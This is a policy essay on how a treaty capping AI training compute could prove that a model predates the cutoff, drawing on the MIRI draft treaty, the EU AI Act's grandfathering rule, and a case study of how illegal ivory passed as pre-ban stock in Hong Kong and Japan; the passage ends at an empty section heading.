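# Proving that an AI model was trained before a compute cap took effect

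## Why a compute cap must know when a model was trained

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, which determine how the model responds to any input. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with weights that are close to random, and a program feeds data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this until the developer stops the run. In the first and usually longest phase, pre-training, the model acquires general abilities from a very large body of data. Later phases, called post-training, adapt it to particular tasks, and fine-tuning is a common form of this. During a run, the developer also periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

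All of this is arithmetic, so the amount of training can be measured by counting operations. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Chip speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. Training totals are so large that researchers write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24 FLOP, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

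A compute cap limits the number of FLOP that anyone may use to train a model. Whoever writes the cap must decide whether to exempt models that already exceed it. A grandfathered model is one that exceeds the cap but stays lawful because its developer trained it before a set date, the cutoff. This exemption gives developers a motive for backdating, which means claiming that a model trained after the cutoff was trained before it.

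### A draft cap and the models it spares

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a detailed proposal for a cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, wrote it as a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

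They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use training compute as a proxy and set three thresholds. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run before starting it, hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers may train without oversight. The third threshold, 10^23 FLOP, applies to post-training and is the one that matters for existing models.

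Scher and colleagues define post-training as any training run that follows a model's pre-training, and also as "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". A developer who owns a model from before the agreement may therefore keep using and training it, provided that no further run exceeds 10^23 FLOP. A run at that limit adds 10 percent to the original compute of a model that took 10^24 FLOP. It adds about 3 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and was near the state of the art in August 2025, and 0.1 percent for a model that took 10^26 FLOP. The same two limits, 10^24 and 10^23, appear in *Article IV* of a related treaty text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

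The exemption exists partly because no treaty could realistically stop people from using models whose weights are already public. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train as of mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them. But the drafters thought it was feasible to prevent large modifications. They also want the public to keep the benefits of current AI, and their commentary names existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of AI chips.

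Article IV prohibits training a model above 10^24 FLOP but not possessing one, so finding such a model after the agreement takes effect does not by itself prove a violation. The developer may have trained it before then, the coalition may have authorized an exception (the draft allows them for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles), or someone may have broken the cap. The inspectorate will have records of any authorized exception. If there was no exception, whether the training broke the cap depends entirely on when it took place.

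### How the draft handles dates

The draft contains no method for settling that choice. None of its fifteen articles requires anyone to list the models that exist when it enters into force, to deposit copies of them, or to prove that a given model is one of them. The definition of post-training depends on the word "created", which the draft does not define.

For chips, by contrast, each state must submit a register within 120 days of entry into force, covering every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The register must show the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and the state must update it at least every 90 days. An appendix on locating chips lists sales records, satellite images, power consumption, interviews, sting operations and whistleblowers. These are all ways to find hardware, and none of them would identify a model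 or its age.

Another appendix, which sketches the stages by which states might approach the full agreement, is the closest the draft comes to an inventory of models. In the second stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly disclosures on the purpose, capabilities, hardware and data center locations of their most consequential AI systems, but explicitly not their weights or algorithms. Other countries might volunteer how many large models they have above agreed thresholds. Such a count would be of some use, since a country that declared twelve models and later operated thirteen would have to account for the extra one. But a count doesn't identify the models, so a state could replace one with another without changing the total.

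Other proposals appear to have the same gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, sorts the verification and enforcement policies of eight proposed AI agreements, including the MIRI draft, into 34 categories. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations, but no category covers a registry of models or a check on when a developer trained one. The closest categories are cryptographic proof of training and the rerunning of declared workloads, which test whether a declared run took place as described. The categories are broad and could obscure a minor provision in one of the eight texts, so this suggests neglect but doesn't prove that nobody has raised the point.

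Chip monitoring could date models by exclusion, but only if no large cluster escaped the count. If inspectors watched every large cluster from the first day, nobody could carry out a new run above the cap, so any large model that turned up must have been trained before the cap took effect. Scher and colleagues treat covert state projects as one of the two main threats to the agreement, and they estimate that registering the smallest covered clusters would take until the second year.

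The question of when a model was trained comes up again in the draft's account of monitoring. Inspectors at a declared data center would first check whether its chips are running existing AIs or training new ones. A model trained in secret is useful at scale only when it runs on many chips, and at a monitored facility it would look like any other AI in use. To decide whether it counts as "existing", the inspectors would need a list of existing models or some evidence of the model's age, and the draft provides neither.

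### What a false date is worth

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP after the cutoff and the inspectorate accepts it as a grandfathered model. The run exceeded the cap by a factor of a hundred, and no lawful competitor can use nearly as much compute, because everyone else must stay below 10^24 FLOP. The owner may also train the model further within the post-training limit, like the owner of any genuine old model.

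Such a run takes little time. By the draft's estimate, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents performs 10^24 FLOP in about 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes a little under twelve days, and a cluster a tenth the size would need about 117 days for the same run. A model finished less than two weeks after the cutoff could therefore exceed the cap a hundredfold. Evidence that dates a model only to the nearest half-year would not reveal the breach.

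A false date also becomes more valuable over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued for two years after the cutoff, a run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model that would have needed about 9 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods of the cutoff date. The draft would restrict research on such algorithms, partly for this reason, so the factor under an agreement should be lower. Still, a backdated model would have an old model's privileges and the benefit of newer methods, which a genuine grandfathered model could gain only through post-training.

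The uncertainty in the estimate of 50 to 100 existing models makes the problem harder. The estimate was made outside the companies, when public data gave confident compute figures for only some models, and it is likely to miss models that developers never announced. If nobody knows whether there are 60 grandfathered models or 90, one more attracts no attention. Openly released models pose little difficulty, because many people downloaded the weights and can confirm that they existed. Models that companies kept to themselves are harder to verify, and outsiders also know the least about their abilities.

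Mistaking an old model for a new one is also dangerous. Under Article II, development that breaks the limits without authorization counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, and Article XII allows states to respond to such attempts with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber operations or military strikes on AI hardware. A developer who could not prove an old model's age would have good reason to fear being taken for a violator.

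A company that learns of the cutoff six months ahead may rush to start a large training run and finish it in time. This differs from backdating because the model really does predate the cutoff and the company has not lied about it. Techniques for dating models can't settle whether the cap should exempt such a model. That decision belongs to those who choose the cutoff, and they may want to set it earlier than the date the agreement enters into force.

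### Which event the date refers to

Training takes weeks or months, and a model goes on changing after its first release, so at least four events could determine whether it was "trained before the cutoff": the start of pre-training, the moment the run passes the cap, the last change to the weights, or the model's release to the public or to customers.

The start and end of a model's training, its release and any later fine-tuning can fall on different sides of the cutoff. One developer might finish training a model with 10^26 FLOP a month before the cutoff but not have released it by then. Another might have released a model of the same size a year before the cutoff and fine-tune it a month after the cutoff, using 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half of what the MIRI draft permits. A third might be halfway through a training run on the day of the cutoff.

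| Event that fixes the date | Finished but unreleased | Released, then fine-tuned after the cutoff | Half complete at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of pre-training | Old | Old | Old, including everything still to come |
| Run passes the cap | Old | Old | Old, including everything still to come |
| Last change to the weights | Old | New | Checkpoint old, finished model new |
| Release | New | Old version exempt; new version needs a further rule | New |

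Dating a model by the start of pre-training protects honest developers' investments in runs already under way. But it exempts any amount of later training, so a run that had used 10^22 FLOP by the cutoff could continue to 10^26 or beyond and still count as old. It is also unclear what counts as the start, because developers commonly run smaller experiments first and sometimes carry their results into the main run.

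The moment when a run passes the cap seems better suited to a law about FLOP, because that is when the model becomes one the law would forbid. In practice, this moment is close to the start of training unless the cluster is small. On the cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents mentioned above, a run passes 10^24 FLOP within three hours and may continue for many days, whereas with 100 H100-equivalents it takes about 117 days to pass the cap. Passing the cap leaves no trace outside the developer's own logs, and its exact time depends on how operations are counted. The MIRI draft counts either the equivalent number of operations at half precision (a 16-bit number format) or the operations in the format actually used, whichever is higher, so a log that uses another convention could give a different date.

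If a model's training date is the date its weights last changed, the inspectorate has a definite test, which is whether the file existed in its present form at the cutoff. The unreleased model passes and the fine-tuned one fails. On a strict reading, a developer who repaired a security fault in an old model would turn it into an illegal new one. Companies would then have a reason to leave known faults unrepaired, contrary to the aim of a safety agreement.

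Using the release date to decide which models are new has the advantage that releases are public. But it would count an unreleased model as new even if its developer had held it back for months of safety testing, and it would reward a competitor who put an untested model on sale the day before the cutoff. It also would not work for a model that a company or government uses in-house and never intends to sell.

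The MIRI draft's "created" most naturally refers to the end of pre-training, which makes the unreleased model old. The fine-tuned model also stays old, and its later training falls under the limit of 10^23 FLOP. The wording is unclear about the half-complete run. If the unfinished model already counts as "created", its owner may add 10^23 FLOP in a further run, a tiny fraction of what was planned. If it does not, the run is a training run above 10^24 FLOP and has to stop. The practical difference is small, but the checkpoint's status remains unclear. It is a working model, quite possibly a strong one, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, yet under the second reading it was never "created".

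A combined rule would handle the three cases more cleanly than a rule based on any one event. It would treat every set of weights that exists at the cutoff as old, whether or not it is finished or released, and count all later training against a fixed allowance. The draft comes close to this for finished models and would only need to define "created" to include checkpoints. The rule would replace the question of when a model was trained with the narrower questions of which weights existed at the cutoff and how much compute has been used to train them since. A fine-tuning allowance of any size also raises the separate problem of how much a model can change before it is no longer the same model.

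### The European rule for models already on the market

The European Union's AI Act, though not a compute cap, already contains a cutoff for AI models based on release date. The Act places documentation and transparency duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It places further duties on providers of the most advanced ones, which it describes as posing systemic risk. Article 111(3), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of models that "have been placed on the market before 2 August 2025" until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's introduction to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the same dates and states that the guidelines, though not legally binding, will guide enforcement.

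The privilege is thus a two-year delay, and it covers only part of the Act. The prohibitions in Article 5 apply to every AI system regardless of when it reached the market, as the European Commission states on its service desk for the Act. Developers would be much more tempted to falsify a date under a compute cap, where it would give them a model that nobody else may build, than in Europe, where it would only postpone some paperwork.

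Placing a model on the market is a convenient event for an official who has to check a date. *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025), a commentary on the guidelines by the law firm Clifford Chance, explains that this includes offering a model for the first time through a software library, cloud service or API, uploading it to a public catalogue for download, and building it into a mobile app in an app store. Nearly all of these leave records with someone other than the provider. Copying the model onto a customer's own machines also counts, and the customer can confirm the date.

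Under the guidelines, a model whose training ended in July 2025 got no grace period if it was released in September. This is consistent with the Act, which regulates what providers offer to others. Clifford Chance reports that providers who on 2 August 2025 had trained, were training or were planning to train a model with systemic risk, for placing on the market after that date, were expected to notify the Commission within two weeks. As a by-product, developers were expected to declare the models they had in hand shortly after the cutoff, which the MIRI draft does not require.

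Even so, it can be hard for outsiders to see when a model was placed on the market. Only the Union market counts, so a model that went on sale in the United States in June 2025 but in Europe only that autumn missed the date. If a company outside the Union passes its model to another firm, which builds it into a product for Europe, the model counts as placed on the market when the product arrives there. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission's questions and answers, also treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk. The event that sets the date for a very large model used inside one company may therefore be one that only the company saw.

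Release dates don't settle how to treat a fine-tuned model either. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, an analysis by another law firm, Simmons & Simmons, finds the rule clear when the original and the modified version were released on the same side of 2 August 2025. If both reached the market before that date, both have until 2027 to comply, and if both came later, neither does. The unclear case is an original released before that date and modified after it. Clifford Chance finds only partial answers in the guidelines. When the original provider makes the change, everything after the model's "large pre-training run" appears to belong to the same model, and only another large pre-training run produces a new one. When another company makes the change, it becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

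For the original provider, the European rule starts from when a model was released but ends up depending on when it was trained. A release date shows that some model was available by a certain day. To tell whether today's model is the same one, an official must know whether a second large pre-training run took place, and such runs happen out of public view. A cap would face this problem sooner and more acutely, because it directly forbids new large pre-training runs.

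### Two kinds of dating proof

Whichever event a rule uses, the evidence about it comes in two forms. Proof of existence by a date shows that a file existed at that time. The clearest example is a model whose weights were publicly downloadable before the cutoff, so that many unconnected people hold identical copies. Proof of later origin shows that a model contains something that could not have existed before a given time. For example, a model that describes in detail an event from the spring after the cutoff, without being given the information, must have received some training after that event.

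Let T be the moment when the weights took their present form, and C the cutoff. Proof of existence by a date e shows that T is no later than e. Proof of later origin with a date s shows that T is no earlier than s. If e falls on or before C, the claim that the weights are old is true. If s falls after C, the claim is false. If s falls before C and e falls after it, the claim could be true or false.

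Suppose a compute cap takes effect on 1 January, and in June a developer presents the inspectorate with a model that no outsider has seen before. The latest datable information in the model is a news story from the previous October, so training finished sometime between October and June. The inspectorate would see the same evidence from an honest developer who finished in November as from one who trained in February on data gathered in the autumn and claimed an earlier date.

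Proof of existence can confirm an honest claim that a model predates the cap. A developer without this proof may still be telling the truth, because many developers keep their weights secret for ordinary commercial reasons. Proof of later origin can refute a false claim, but failing to find it doesn't confirm that the model is old, because a new model can be trained on old data.

How much the proofs can establish depends on which training event the rule uses. If finished weights existed at the cutoff, pre-training had already started and the run had already passed the cap, so proof of existence works equally well for all three events. Proof of later origin shows only that training continued after the cutoff. That contradicts a claim that the weights have not changed since, but not a claim that pre-training had begun or that the run had passed the cap by then. If the rule uses either of those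 events, a developer could admit that the model knows about recent news and still claim that it is old, and nothing in the model's contents would disprove this.

The MIRI draft has a milder version of the same problem, because it permits further training of old models up to 10^23 FLOP. If a grandfathered model contains knowledge of events after the cutoff, that knowledge may come from lawful fine-tuning. To use it as evidence of a violation, an inspector would have to show that the later training exceeded the allowance, or compare the model with a copy of the weights from the cutoff, if anyone kept one.

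Honest developers will often have gaps in their evidence, and European regulators seem to expect this. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that providers of models from before August 2025 need not retrain them where that is not feasible, but must disclose and justify any missing information. That is tolerable for documentation requirements. Under a cap, accepting such explanations would let through any backdated model whose training data was old enough, while refusing them would outlaw genuine old models whose owners kept poor records. Better dating techniques can reduce the number of models whose dates are in doubt, but the outcome for the rest depends on a legal rule about who must prove what.

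## How illegal ivory passed as pre-ban stock after 1989

The ivory trade has already faced a similar cutoff. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) is a treaty that controls cross-border trade in wild animals and plants. In 1989 its members voted to end international commercial trade in African elephant ivory, and the ban took effect on 18 January 1990. It did not cover sales within a country, so a dealer in Hong Kong or Tokyo could keep selling tusks that had arrived earlier. A tusk from an elephant killed in 1995 looks the same as one from 1985, so a dealer could pass off the newer tusk as the older one and sell it openly. For decades, officials relied mainly on owners' declarations to tell which ivory was old.

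### The registrations of 1986

The trouble began before the ban, in 1985, when the CITES members adopted a quota system under which each African country with elephants would declare how many tusks it meant to export each year. Large stocks were already outside Africa, so the members gave their holders one chance to bring them into the system. Dealers could trade any raw ivory that their government reported to the CITES Secretariat by 1 December 1986, without having to show where it came from.

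Twelve states registered 118,884 tusks, according to CITES's *Secretariat Report on Operation of the Quota System* (1987). Burundi, which has no elephant population, registered 17,848 tusks weighing 89.5 tonnes. Singapore registered 55,819 tusks weighing 270.5 tonnes, as well as cut pieces. Together they held more than half of the registered weight. The Secretariat accepted that all of Burundi's ivory and most of Singapore's had left its countries of origin illegally.

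Critics considered this an amnesty for smugglers and argued that the Secretariat should have refused the ivory, or that governments should have confiscated it or fined its owners. The Secretariat replied that importing ivory without papers had been legal in Burundi and Singapore at the time, so there were no grounds for confiscation. The members had also known that some of the stock would be illegal, though most had not realized how much. They accepted it so that all existing ivory would be on a register and nobody could later bring in newly smuggled tusks as "old stock".

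That reasoning holds only if the stock has stopped growing when the register opens, and this stock was still growing. Traders had been moving ivory out of Africa because they feared the quotas, and the analysts who ran the trade database for CITES estimated that 400 to 500 tonnes had piled up in Burundi, Singapore, Macau and the United Arab Emirates in about eighteen months. The analysts believed that at least 100 tonnes of Singapore's declared stock had recently arrived from Somalia, Burundi and Dubai. Macau registered 22 tonnes, although a CITES officer had seen several times that amount there earlier in the year. The Macau authorities suggested that smugglers had taken much of the rest out, probably to Singapore.

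Registration made all of this ivory legal to trade. Dealers shipped Burundi's tusks to Belgium and sent many of them on to Hong Kong. Webber, Shepherd and Krishnasamy report in the bulletin of TRAFFIC, which monitors wildlife trade, that most of Singapore's tusks went to Hong Kong and Japan. By 1989, a Hong Kong dealer could hold tusks that had valid CITES papers but had only become legal through an entry in the 1986 register.

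### Hong Kong counts its ivory

Hong Kong, then a British colony, was the world's largest ivory-carving centre in the 1970s and 1980s. *Closing Strategy*, a TRAFFIC report on the city's market (Lau, Xu and colleagues, 2017), puts Hong Kong's stock in June 1989 at 497 tonnes of raw ivory and 168 tonnes of carved ivory. The government's estimate at the time of the CITES vote was 670 tonnes. Britain entered a reservation for the colony, which exempted it from the ban for six months so that dealers could sell down their stock.

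Hong Kong began licensing the possession of more than 5 kg of ivory on 12 January 1990, and the recorded total immediately fell by 196 tonnes to 474. In *Hong Kong and the ivory trade* (1990), a British Foreign and Commonwealth Office file, officials attributed the drop to better data and a small quantity of exports. Of the 474 tonnes, 358 had full CITES documents and 116 had none, in some cases because the ivory was older than the convention. This was awkward for the government, which had previously said that all of the ivory had come in under CITES procedures. Dealers could not export the undocumented ivory, but they could keep it and sell it in Hong Kong.

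*The Illusion of Control* (Knights, Hofford and colleagues, 2015), a report for the campaign group WildAid, quotes a 1992 account by another campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA). The EIA pointed out that the first figure came from the traders who owned the ivory and the second from the authorities. It feared that smugglers had taken the difference to Japan, where officials were regularly seizing ivory from Hong Kong. The ledger that was supposed to track the old stock began with a large unexplained gap. Either almost 200 tonnes had left with hardly any record, or the government had been relying on a total that was 40 percent too high.

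The six-month exemption did little to clear the stock because world demand had collapsed. *Hong Kong and the ivory trade* (Marsden 1990), also from the British files, put exports in that period at about 6 tonnes. Almost all the ivory stayed in Hong Kong, where dealers could sell it with no time limit.

British officials were confident that smugglers would not add to Hong Kong's legal stock. They argued in the FCO file that no new ivory could enter the market legally because Hong Kong had banned imports in June 1989, and that smuggling made no sense when the legal stock was so large. This was a fair argument in 1990, when traders said the value of their ivory had halved, but it depended on a glut. Smuggling became worth the risk as dealers sold the old ivory and buyers from mainland China drove up demand from the mid-2000s.

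### How new ivory took the place of old

The main control was a one-page form called a Licence to Possess. It listed the holder's name, the address of the premises and the weight of ivory kept there. Whole tusks and larger cut pieces carried serial numbers, but carvings did not, so a tusk could no longer be identified once somebody carved it.

Suppose a dealer has a licence for 100 kg of carvings and sells 10 kg. The stock should fall to 90 kg, but a dishonest dealer can leave the sale out of the records and replace the sold pieces with 10 kg of carvings from a newly smuggled tusk. An inspector who weighs every piece will still find the 100 kg that the licence allows. Because nothing on the form connects the licence to particular carvings, the dealer can repeat the exchange for as long as the licence lasts.

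Dealers had to enter each transaction on a record sheet within three days. Officials could ask for the sheets at any time, but they mostly looked at them after a tip-off or when a licence came up for renewal, which was every two years at first and every five from about 2000. They seldom had a customs record to compare with a sale, because over 90 percent of buyers were visitors from mainland China, most of whom took their purchases home without the required permits. After a change in the law in 2006, owners no longer needed a licence for ivory they held privately. According to Knights and colleagues, owners could move pieces out of the commercial stock and back again, and the government had no figures for ivory outside that stock.

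In 2015 investigators posing as buyers recorded dealers describing the exchange. *The Hard Truth* (Lo and Edwards, 2015), a report for WWF-Hong Kong, draws on the same recordings as Knights and colleagues. One dealer explained that the government had recorded only the weight of his stock, so "I can simply exchange with anything". Another offered to fill any order below 10 tonnes and to ship smuggled ivory from Africa, although the largest stock held by any licensed trader was 6 tonnes. WildAid's investigators also visited 94 shops and found only one that displayed its licence as the law required.

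These recordings cover three traders who were trying to make a sale and may have exaggerated. They are good evidence that people in the trade knew about the gap in the licences, but they don't show how much ivory went through it. *Hong Kong's delayed ivory ban endangers African elephants* (Gibson, Hofford and colleagues, 2018) reports that a man who represented ivory traders on a government advisory committee was later prosecuted for illegally selling ivory from elephants killed after the ban.

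The government defended its licences throughout, maintaining that there was no evidence that legal sales provided cover for smuggled ivory. In 2015 an assistant director of the responsible department called the controls strict. Lau and colleagues criticise the system but acknowledge that it originally went further than CITES required. Some dealers had wanted stricter rules. The man who described the exchange told the investigators that he had proposed a certificate for every carving when the ban came in, and that officials had thought it too much trouble.

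Many dealers outside Hong Kong who claimed to sell old ivory were probably telling the truth. When Webber and colleagues surveyed 100 shops in Singapore in 2012, the vendors all described their ivory as old stock that was hard to sell. The surveyors found 365 pieces, almost 95 percent fewer than in a survey ten years earlier, and concluded that most of what remained was unsold stock from before the ban. A closed stock should shrink over time, as Singapore's did, and Hong Kong's critics argued that the supply there had not shrunk enough.

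### What the stock figures can show

The best-known argument against the Hong Kong system is that its legal ivory lasted too long. Knights and colleagues calculated that, at the sales rates of most earlier years, the legal stock should have run out by 2004. Government figures that Lo and Edwards reproduce show roughly where this date comes from. Registered stock fell from 345 tonnes in 1994 to 307 tonnes in 1995, and at that rate the remaining ivory would have lasted about eight more years. Yet dealers still had 236 tonnes on the register in 2004 and 111.3 tonnes in 2014.

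The calculation assumes that sales continued at the earlier pace, but the register shows that reported sales slowed. The stock fell by only 8 tonnes between 1998 and 2003. Dealers may have been replacing what they sold, but the trade also stagnated after the ban, and slow sales would have produced the same figures. Lau and colleagues also warn that the counting method changed. The register covered both private and commercial ivory until the 2006 law took full effect, and only commercial ivory from 2010. Most of the drop from 232 tonnes in 2008 to 121 in 2010 therefore came from removing private ivory from the count rather than from sales.

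The years after 2010 are a better test because the counting method stayed the same and demand from mainland China was strong. Knights and colleagues estimate that the commercial stock fell by only 6.6 tonnes in 2014, a year with 47 million visitors from the mainland. Lo and Edwards cite a survey that counted 30,856 ivory items on display in 72 shops. The registered stock rose from 116.5 tonnes in 2011 to 118.7 in 2012, which could not happen if people only sold from it.

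The rise in the stock could have lawful explanations. CITES still allowed trade in ivory acquired before the convention first covered African elephants in 1976, and Lau and colleagues count imports of 6,056 pieces and a further 4,554 kg between 2010 and 2014. Owners could also have moved private pieces back into commerce. But if these explanations are right, the stock was never closed to new ivory, and an inspector could not have caught a dishonest dealer by checking whether the total fell. Officials had no record of sales other than the sellers' own, so they could not distinguish dealers who sold slowly and honestly from dealers who sold quickly and replaced what they sold with illegal ivory.

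### Dating a tusk by its carbon

The ivory itself is better evidence of when an elephant died. Nuclear weapons tests in the atmosphere sharply raised the air's level of carbon-14, a rare radioactive form of carbon. The level peaked in the early 1960s and has fallen since, and scientists call the graph of this rise and fall the bomb curve. Plants take up carbon from the air, elephants eat the plants, and tusks add new layers throughout the elephant's life. A laboratory can therefore measure the carbon-14 in a layer of ivory and find the year when the air had the same level. The newest layer, at the root, gives the approximate year of death.

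Cerling, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *14-Carbon demonstrates that some illegal ivory is being taken from government stockpiles*, tested carbon-14 dating on East African animal tissues of known date. The dates were off by about one year, give or take another year, partly because animals eat plants that are not freshly grown. Carbon-14 levels rose around 1960 and later fell, so a single reading can match two dates decades apart. A second sample from an older layer of the same tusk shows which date is right. The result gives both an earliest and a latest date, so it can show that an elephant died before the ban or after it.

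In 2016 Cerling's group used this method to make 231 measurements of ivory from 14 large seizures between 2002 and 2014. About 90 percent of the ivory came from elephants killed within three years of the seizure, according to a summary by Gibson and colleagues. Cerling's group concluded that little ivory from old stockpiles was entering the illegal trade.

The finding is about smuggled shipments, so it cannot be applied directly to the ivory in Hong Kong's shops. Some of the shipments had been seized in Hong Kong, so fresh ivory was reaching the port. Dealers could have sold it under their licences, but smugglers could also have taken it straight to the mainland. Customs officers caught only a fraction of the traffic, and the shipments they caught may not be typical. Finding out what share of the shop stock was illegal would have required testing a random sample of carvings, but Lo and Edwards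 report that the government did no regular testing and that Hong Kong had no laboratory equipped for it.

A carving is also harder to date than a tusk. Without the root, a laboratory can find only when that piece of ivory grew. An elephant can live for about 70 years, so a figurine from the tip of a tusk might contain carbon from the 1970s even if poachers killed the animal in 2010. Dating can therefore prove that a carving is illegal, if the ivory grew after the ban, but it cannot prove that a carving is legal.

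Even an accurate early date may not settle the main question. In their 2022 paper, Cerling and colleagues examined four more seizures, made from 2017 to 2019. Ivory seized in Angola, Hong Kong and Singapore was again mostly less than three years old. The fourth seizure was 3.3 tonnes in Uganda, and nine of its eleven samples came from elephants that had died between 1985 and 1988. Some of the tusks had CITES markings from a second Burundian stockpile of about 84 tonnes, which the government was supposed to have kept under guard since the late 1980s.

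Burundi had banned the ivory trade in November 1987 and taken control of the traders' stocks. CITES's *Ivory Stocks in Burundi* (2004) records that the traders' ivory was undoubtedly illegal in origin, but that they had imported it legally under Burundian law. The tusks seized in Uganda therefore predated the international ban but were still contraband. A CITES representative had inspected the stockpile in 1989 and concluded that most of it was old ivory, but these nine elephants had died only one to four years before the inspection. Nine tusks are weak evidence of the age of 84 tonnes of ivory, especially since the researchers deliberately included marked ones, but they suggest that the inspection was a poor substitute for measuring the ivory's age.

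### Japan's dating rule and the end of Hong Kong's trade

Japanese law required owners to register a whole tusk before selling it, but WildAid notes that until 2019 they did not need verifiable proof of how, when or where they had obtained it. From 1 July 2019, owners had to prove a whole tusk's age by carbon dating to register it.

Owners hurried to register before the rule took effect. They registered less than 20 tonnes a year until recently, then about 30 tonnes in 2018 and another 10 in the first half of 2019, according to Environment Ministry figures cited in The Japan Times (2019). Ministry officials thought owners were taking advantage of the lax system while it lasted. Some may only have wanted to avoid the trouble of a test. Nobody dated the tusks registered in the rush, so it is impossible to say how many were illegal.

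The new rule also left out most of Japan's ivory, since it did not cover cut or carved ivory or the 170 tonnes of tusks already in stock (Nuwer, 2019, *Japan's new rules for curbing ivory trade won't work, many experts say*). According to the EIA, registered businesses only had to certify their own cut pieces and products. Japan's Ministry of the Environment points out in *Conservation and Sustainable Use of Wildlife* that businesses must also register all their whole tusks and record which tusk each cut piece came from, and that the maximum fine has risen from 500,000 to 100 million yen. The ministry also treats the tusks that Japan imported in 1999 and 2009 with special permission from CITES as lawful. A tusk from an elephant that died after 1990 is therefore not always illegal in Japan, and officials still need the paperwork to interpret the carbon date.

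According to Lau and colleagues, Hong Kong tried to fix its system in 2015 with a full stocktake, photographs and tamper-proof hologram labels for pieces over 100 g, and carbon dating for suspicious-looking ivory. But dealers had to apply the labels only when they renewed their licences, so those who had renewed shortly before the change could sell unlabelled pieces for years. The registered stock fell from 111 tonnes in 2014 to 78 in 2015, the year the stocktake began. Better counting, faster sales and transfers to private owners could each have caused the drop.

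The government eventually stopped trying to separate old ivory from new. It announced a phase-out in 2016, and the legislature passed a ban in January 2018 under which all licences would expire by 30 December 2021. Gibson and colleagues objected to the delay because it kept a legal market open for illegal ivory. The phase-out plan exempted antiques, so age still mattered, but with an earlier cutoff. Lau and colleagues urged the government to mark and record antiques too, so that nobody could pass off newer ivory as antique.

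### Four failures and what they mean for a compute cap

CITES's first failure was registering ivory of doubtful origin. The same could happen under a compute cap if regulators accepted developers' lists of existing models without verification, especially if the filing period were long. If the deadline were 120 days, as it is for the chip register in the MIRI draft, a large cluster could complete several training runs of 10^26 FLOP between the cutoff and the deadline. Without a check on dates, developers could list each resulting model as trained before the cutoff.

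Hong Kong's licences also did not identify individual carvings. CITES had shown that this was possible for raw tusks. From 1986 its database held a number for each tusk in legal trade, combining a country code, a serial number, the year and the weight. In the first year it revealed that a Hong Kong exporter had used the same tusk numbers on several permits for shipments to Macau. Other duplicates were innocent. South African offices had mistakenly given several hundred tusks the same number, and a trader in Sudan had restarted his numbering at 1 on each of his five permits. A count of models, like a total weight of ivory, would not identify individual items, and even a good numbering system would produce false alarms for inspectors to sort out.

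A third weakness was that nobody outside the shops audited the balances. Inspectors needed an independent record of the ivory coming in and going out, because a dealer who replaced what he sold would have had the right total at every weighing. The equivalent under a compute cap might be to compare the chips a developer owns with the work they have done.

Finally, physical dating came too late. Japan applied it only to new registrations, when 170 tonnes were already in stock, so it could not catch earlier false entries in the register. Hong Kong waited 25 years and then tested only suspicious pieces. Each of these failures could have occurred without the others. For example, serial numbers would not have made Burundi's tusks legal, and carbon dating alone would not have stopped a dealer from selling new carvings from old-looking parts of a tusk.

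Ivory takes in carbon from the air as it grows, so a laboratory can estimate its age even if nobody kept a record. An AI model's weights are only numbers and do not age. A file may carry a creation date, but its owner can change it. If two developers hold identical weights, no measurement of the files can show which copy is older. An inspectorate that failed to collect evidence at the cutoff could not make up for it with a laboratory test twenty years later.

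In other ways, weights are easier to control. CITES inspectors struggled to identify tusks because numbers written in felt pen became illegible and the tusks' weight changed slightly in transit. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, identifies a set of weights exactly. Weights are also easy to copy, so a developer could deposit a complete copy of a model and keep using it, which no ivory dealer could do with a tusk. Hong Kong's officials faced tens of thousands of small carvings, while a cap like the one in the MIRI draft would exempt perhaps a hundred models. Identifying each item seemed too much trouble to officials in 1990, but that would be a weak excuse for not identifying each model.

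Critics of Hong Kong's ivory trade relied on a simple test: ivory leaves the shop when someone buys it, so a legal stock that never shrinks is suspicious. This test doesn't work for AI models, because a developer can sell the use of a grandfathered model to millions of customers and still have the whole model. Continued sales are therefore not suspicious in themselves, however long they last.

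## Registering a model's weights at the cutoff

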